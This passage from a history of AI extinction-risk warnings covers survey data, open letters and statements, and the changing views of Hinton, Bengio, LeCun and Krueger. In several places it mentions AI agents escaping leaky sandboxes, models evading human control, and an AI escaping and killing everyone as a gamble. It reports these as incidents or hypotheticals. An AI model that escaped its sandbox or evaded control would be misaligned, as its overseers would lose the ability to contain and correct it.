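The Pew Research Center has asked Americans a simpler question several times, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited:

| Date of survey | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |

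Concern barely moved between the first two surveys, so Lemoine, the paper on reward and MacAskill's book had little visible effect on it. It rose sharply in the eight months after December 2022, when millions of people were trying chatbots and the warnings were front-page news, and has stayed at about half of respondents since. Pew's question does not mention catastrophe either. When Pew asked the more concerned group in 2021 to give their main reason in their own words, the most common answers were lost jobs and threats to privacy. About one in twelve mentioned AI becoming too powerful or outsmarting people.

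## From 2023: new signatories, changed minds and the dispute over where the warnings came from

In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, campaigners published two warnings that attracted far more attention than the earlier letters. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked laboratories and outside experts to use that time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause.

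The signers asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and build minds that might eventually replace humans. But the letter does not use the word "extinction", and "existential" appears only in the titles of works in its notes. The notes list twelve works as evidence that AI can pose profound risks, eleven of them from before 2023. They include Bostrom's and Russell's books, Carlsmith's report, and the paper on reward by Cohen and his co-authors. The notes also list *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, although Bender and Gebru had warned about quite different things.

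According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The companies did not pause. Futurism's *Steves Unite* later said the letter "pretty much did nothing".

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The Center, an American non-profit, wanted to make it easier to voice such concerns and to show how many experts shared them. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Steve Omohundro, who had described the basic AI drives in 2008, also signed, as did Martin Rees and Ray Kurzweil, whom Rees had once placed on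 the visionary fringe. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that Meta's leaders had not signed.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked for much more in its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists signers as different as Hinton, Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The launch date given here comes from a signer's article in Asia Times; the institute's website gives two wrong dates, September 2025 and March 2026.

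| Text | Characteristic wording | Request | Is extinction named? | Signatures | Some recurring names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | "robust and beneficial" | More research | No | 11,251, open to anyone | Bengio, Hinton, LeCun, Russell, Musk, Suleyman, Wozniak |
| Asilomar Principles, January 2017 | "catastrophic or existential risks" | Planning in proportion to expected impact | No, but existential risk is | 5,720, about a third of them researchers by an earlier count | Bengio, Dragan, Walsh |
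| Letter to the European Commission, June 2020 | "more general" | Laws that also fit future systems | No | Over 120, nearly all academics | Bengio, Russell, Dragan, Tegmark, Walsh |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | "loss of control of our civilization" | A pause of at least six months | No | 31,810, open to anyone | Bengio, Russell, Musk, Tegmark, Wozniak |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | "risk of extinction" | That the world treat the risk as a priority | Yes | Hundreds at first, mainly researchers, executives and public figures | Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Dragan, Suleyman, Tegmark |
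| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | "prohibition" | A ban until two conditions are met | Only in the introduction | 134,015, open to anyone | Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Wozniak |

Bengio signed all six texts and Russell at least five. The heads of the leading companies signed the bluntest warning, which contained no specific demands on them. Futurism reported that Altman, Amodei and Suleyman had not signed the institute's proposal for a prohibition. Musk, who had signed in 2015 and again for the pause, did not sign it either. SiliconANGLE (2025), however, found current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic among the signers.

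The signature totals need as much care as they did in 2015. The pause letter reportedly had over 50,000 signatures within two months, far more than the institute's website shows now. Pranksters had added false names after the letter leaked early, so later checks may have removed many signatures. The 2025 statement's count has grown, from more than 1,000 names in The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* to over 50,000 in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and then to the present total.

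Even prominent signers of the 2025 statement described it differently. The writer in Asia Times called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Tegmark claimed that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have taken this from a poll in which 5 per cent supported unregulated development, but the rest may include people with no firm opinion. A more useful figure from the same poll is that 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

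### Why people signed the pause letter

For a course paper, *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signers of the pause letter for their reasons. They emailed 143 people, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe.

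Some signatories barely agreed with the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both its request and its reasons were wrong, and one anonymous signer had not read the whole text. They signed to slow the race between companies, give cautious developers an excuse, push regulators to act, or get the public's attention. The letter did rather better by those standards than Futurism's verdict suggests.

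Most of the people Struckman and Kupiec heard from worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, the power of a few companies, and the treatment of the low-paid workers who label data. A few shared the institute's main concern. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, argued that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build anything more powerful than GPT-4.

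The sample is small, and people who answer a student's email may differ from those who ignore it. But some of the same signers, including Phillip Isola, Andrew Barto and Pierre Baldi, also signed the later statement about extinction. Isola, of MIT, told Struckman on 8 May, three weeks before the statement came out, that he was most worried about countries turning AI into weapons. Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, talked about propaganda, careless engineering and Wiener's old problem of machines that optimise what people asked for instead of what they wanted. Baldi, of the University of California, Irvine, told Murray that he doubted a worldwide pause was possible but had signed the March letter to raise awareness.

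Their positions were consistent, because someone can want the world to take extinction seriously without thinking it likely or worrying about it more than about war. A signature is therefore weak evidence of a person's main fear, even on a statement as blunt as the one of May 2023. The thousands of signatures on the 2015 letter are even weaker evidence, because that letter was far milder.

People who signed a mild letter could have stronger worries than it expressed. Hinton signed the 2015 letter, and later that year he told Bostrom that he was "in the camp that is hopeless".

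### Hinton

The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), the online version of Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom, ends with a meeting at the Royal Society in London. Bostrom complained there that people thought controlling AI was either hopeless or so easy that it would happen automatically. Hinton, then at Google, told him afterwards that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he then did the research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", echoing Robert Oppenheimer's remark about the atomic bomb.

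Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. He thought a baby could control its mother, because biology has prepared her to respond, but that less intelligent things generally had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton therefore accepted a central premise of his later warnings eight years before he became famous for them, but he later changed his mind about how much time was left. According to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, he had once thought his research might succeed a century later, after his death. He left Google in 2023, and in a New Yorker podcast, *Geoffrey Hinton*, he called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks".

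He also presented a new argument in a talk at Cambridge in May 2023. Digital systems can share what they learn far faster than people can. Bengio, retelling the talk, puts human speech at about 39 bits a second. If learning something changed a billion 16-bit numbers inside one copy of a small model, sending them all at that rate would take about 13 years. A data-centre link carrying 100 billion bits a second would take less than a fifth of a second. Thousands of copies could learn different things and pool the results, so a machine that merely matched human methods of learning would soon know far more than any person. This is a good reason to expect machines to overtake people, but it does not show what goals those machines would have.

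In September 2026 a BBC presenter asked Hinton whether there was a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill everyone, potentially within a decade. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), he replied that nobody knew how to estimate it, but that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* adds that he thought it "very foolish" to assume a figure as low as 1 per cent. The presenter supplied the number, so Hinton's answer is a looser judgement than Ord's or Carlsmith's. The figure is still more than three times the probability of extinction by 2100 given by the AI specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament, and it covers a much shorter period.

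Hinton has since become more worried. In November 2026 the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported (in *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*) that he had warned European leaders in Dublin that machines cleverer than people were now "very close". Until recently he had expected the worst risks to be about ten years away. He began to consider earlier dates after reading forecasts by Paul Christiano, who now says there is a high risk of losing control of AI within three years. Asked about the breach at Hugging Face, Hinton compared it to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and the newspaper quotes him as predicting that AI's Chernobyl is still to come.

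### Bengio

Bengio has explained his change of mind more fully than anyone else. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), he recalled reading a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. He understood the argument about misaligned AI, but it did not change how he felt about his own work. He thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He was glad other people studied safety, and carried on with his own research, "somehow looking the other way".

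When ChatGPT appeared, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some. The Time article *Yoshua Bengio* describes his reaction as "visceral", but he says he became impressed gradually, over a month or two. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to add to neural networks. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had achieved this mostly with more computing power and data, without any new principle. He revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

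He also worried that people could cheaply retrain a harmless model for malicious purposes, and that they could easily turn a chatbot into an agent that pursued goals on the internet, as a program called AutoGPT had shown. He began to read more about safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make such an agent controllable.

Bengio thought psychology had also delayed his change of mind. Researchers want to believe that their work does good, and he found it painful to consider that his own might not. He thought about his 20-month-old grandson. He also warned that his new opinion might be biased, and that confident predictions of doom were as unjustified as calling the danger science fiction.

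He used a story about two physicists to explain why he acted despite this uncertainty. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10 per cent and thought the cautious response was to play it down. Leo Szilard thought it was more cautious to assume that the reaction would happen and prepare for it. Bengio thought Fermi's kind of caution suited scientific claims and Szilard's suited decisions. He now chairs the International AI Safety Report. In March 2026, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon".

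ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave Hinton and Bengio strong evidence about how fast AI was progressing, but much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI would be misaligned. On misalignment, they mostly began to take seriously arguments they had known for years. Their change of mind is therefore a stronger reason for other people to expect advanced AI sooner than to think alignment is harder.

### LeCun

LeCun's views have hardly changed since 2019. Forlini (2026) interviewed him for Fortune that October in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* reports that he still traces the wish to dominate to evolution, as he and Zador did in *Don't Fear the Terminator*. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that LeCun blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky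 sandboxes, the enclosures meant to isolate a system from other computers. A leaky sandbox explains how an agent was able to get out, but not why it did so.

Later that month LeCun gave further reasons in Seoul, which the Korean journalist Park Ji-eun reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026). He called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, outside mathematics and software, current systems only reproduce what people already know. Those exceptions are large, because AI research is mostly mathematics and software. He thought developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft, given proper standards. He also argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no all-powerful machine could suddenly appear. Christiano has long expected gradual progress too, but he is now among the most worried people in the field.

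ChatGPT shortened Bengio's forecast but not LeCun's, because LeCun considers language models a slow route to human-level intelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 to pursue a different route. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), his company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build "world models", which predict the results of possible actions and choose the best. He hopes they will be able to plan and reason, "perhaps all the way to human intelligence".

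In 2019 LeCun called the debate premature because nobody had a design for an autonomous, intelligent machine. Investors are now backing his design for one. A machine that picks whichever action has the best predicted result is very close to the coffee robot they were arguing about, so his case depends more than ever on the safeguards he trusted then.

### Krueger on the silence of researchers

In April 2023, David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, tried to explain in New Scientist why so few of his colleagues had spoken up. His article, *Facing AI extinction*, began with a White House briefing at which the press secretary laughed at a question about whether "literally everyone on Earth will die", a phrase from an essay by Yudkowsky.

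When Krueger entered the field, he knew the arguments about power-seeking but assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry. After ten years he thought they were unworried mainly for cultural and historical reasons. Earlier waves of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment, so by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had turned to narrower tasks. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant, though in his experience the researchers often did not know the arguments themselves. Another obstacle was that no safe experiment can show whether a system will kill everyone.

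He also explained why people might release such a system anyway. Many would accept a 99 per cent chance of becoming phenomenally rich and powerful, even with a 1 per cent chance that the system would escape and kill everyone. If a hundred people independently took that gamble, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent.

Bengio's memories fit Krueger's explanation well, as do Gates's 2022 interviews, in which most of the researchers had never heard of AI alignment. But dismissal cannot be the full explanation, because many respondents to that year's AI Impacts survey took the risk seriously. Some researchers had apparently been worried without saying so in public, the difficulty the Center for AI Safety hoped its statement would overcome.

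### Who started it, and who gains

After the heads of AI companies signed a warning about extinction, many people suspected their motives. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the statement was a marketing ploy on the day it came out. The crudest version of this suspicion is that the company heads invented the danger to make their products sound powerful.

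A stronger version of the argument is that company heads can profit from warnings that they sincerely believe and that other people made first. An AI researcher made this case in The Conversation the next day, arguing that almost everything needed to build ChatGPT was already public, so competitors could copy it and free alternatives would soon follow. A memo apparently leaked from Google said that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting defence against competitors. Altman had suggested that the American government should license developers it trusted to train AI responsibly. A large company can easily afford to qualify for a licence, while a small one may not be able to, and frightened politicians are more likely to create such a system.

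The dates rule out the simplest version of the claim, that AI companies invented the warnings. Turing, Wiener and Good had all raised the danger by the 1960s, and Yudkowsky's institute was founded ten years before DeepMind. The first open letter came out eleven months before OpenAI was founded and six years before Anthropic was.

Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, answered the claim in 2026 with a history of her own involvement. In 2008 she tried to contact Yudkowsky to hear a clearer case for worrying about AI. The next year she stayed for a few months with people who shared his concern, and argued with them because she was not yet convinced AI risk was the most important problem. She remembers about twenty of them in the southern San Francisco Bay Area, and many more on the blogs they read. None of the prominent AI companies existed yet. By 2016 she was surveying researchers about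 extremely bad outcomes. These are one person's memories, and she has a stake in the subject, but they agree with the published record.

Grace's history establishes who had the idea first, but it does not address the complaint of the researcher in The Conversation, which was about who benefits now. That researcher acknowledged that Yudkowsky had been warning people since well before 2020. Altman had published his own warning before he helped to found OpenAI, but when he repeated it in 2023 he also had a product to sell.

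The signatures fit either view of his motives. An executive who used the danger for publicity would sign a sentence that required nothing of him, but not one that would stop his work. An executive who was truly afraid would do the same if he thought a less careful rival would otherwise build the machine.

Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI really believe it could kill everyone and that "this is not a marketing stunt." According to him, executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and admit their fear in private. If so, they understate their fear in public, whereas they would be expected to exaggerate it if the warnings were marketing. He is only one witness, but he had already resigned when he wrote this. Hinton had also left Google, and neither he nor Bengio was selling a chatbot.

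Companies could also gain from playing the danger down. In 2023 LeCun, then at Meta, argued that AI models should be open to everyone, which strict licensing would have made difficult. The White House had not invited Meta to its meeting with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Meta had as much reason to call the fears exaggerated as OpenAI had to repeat them.
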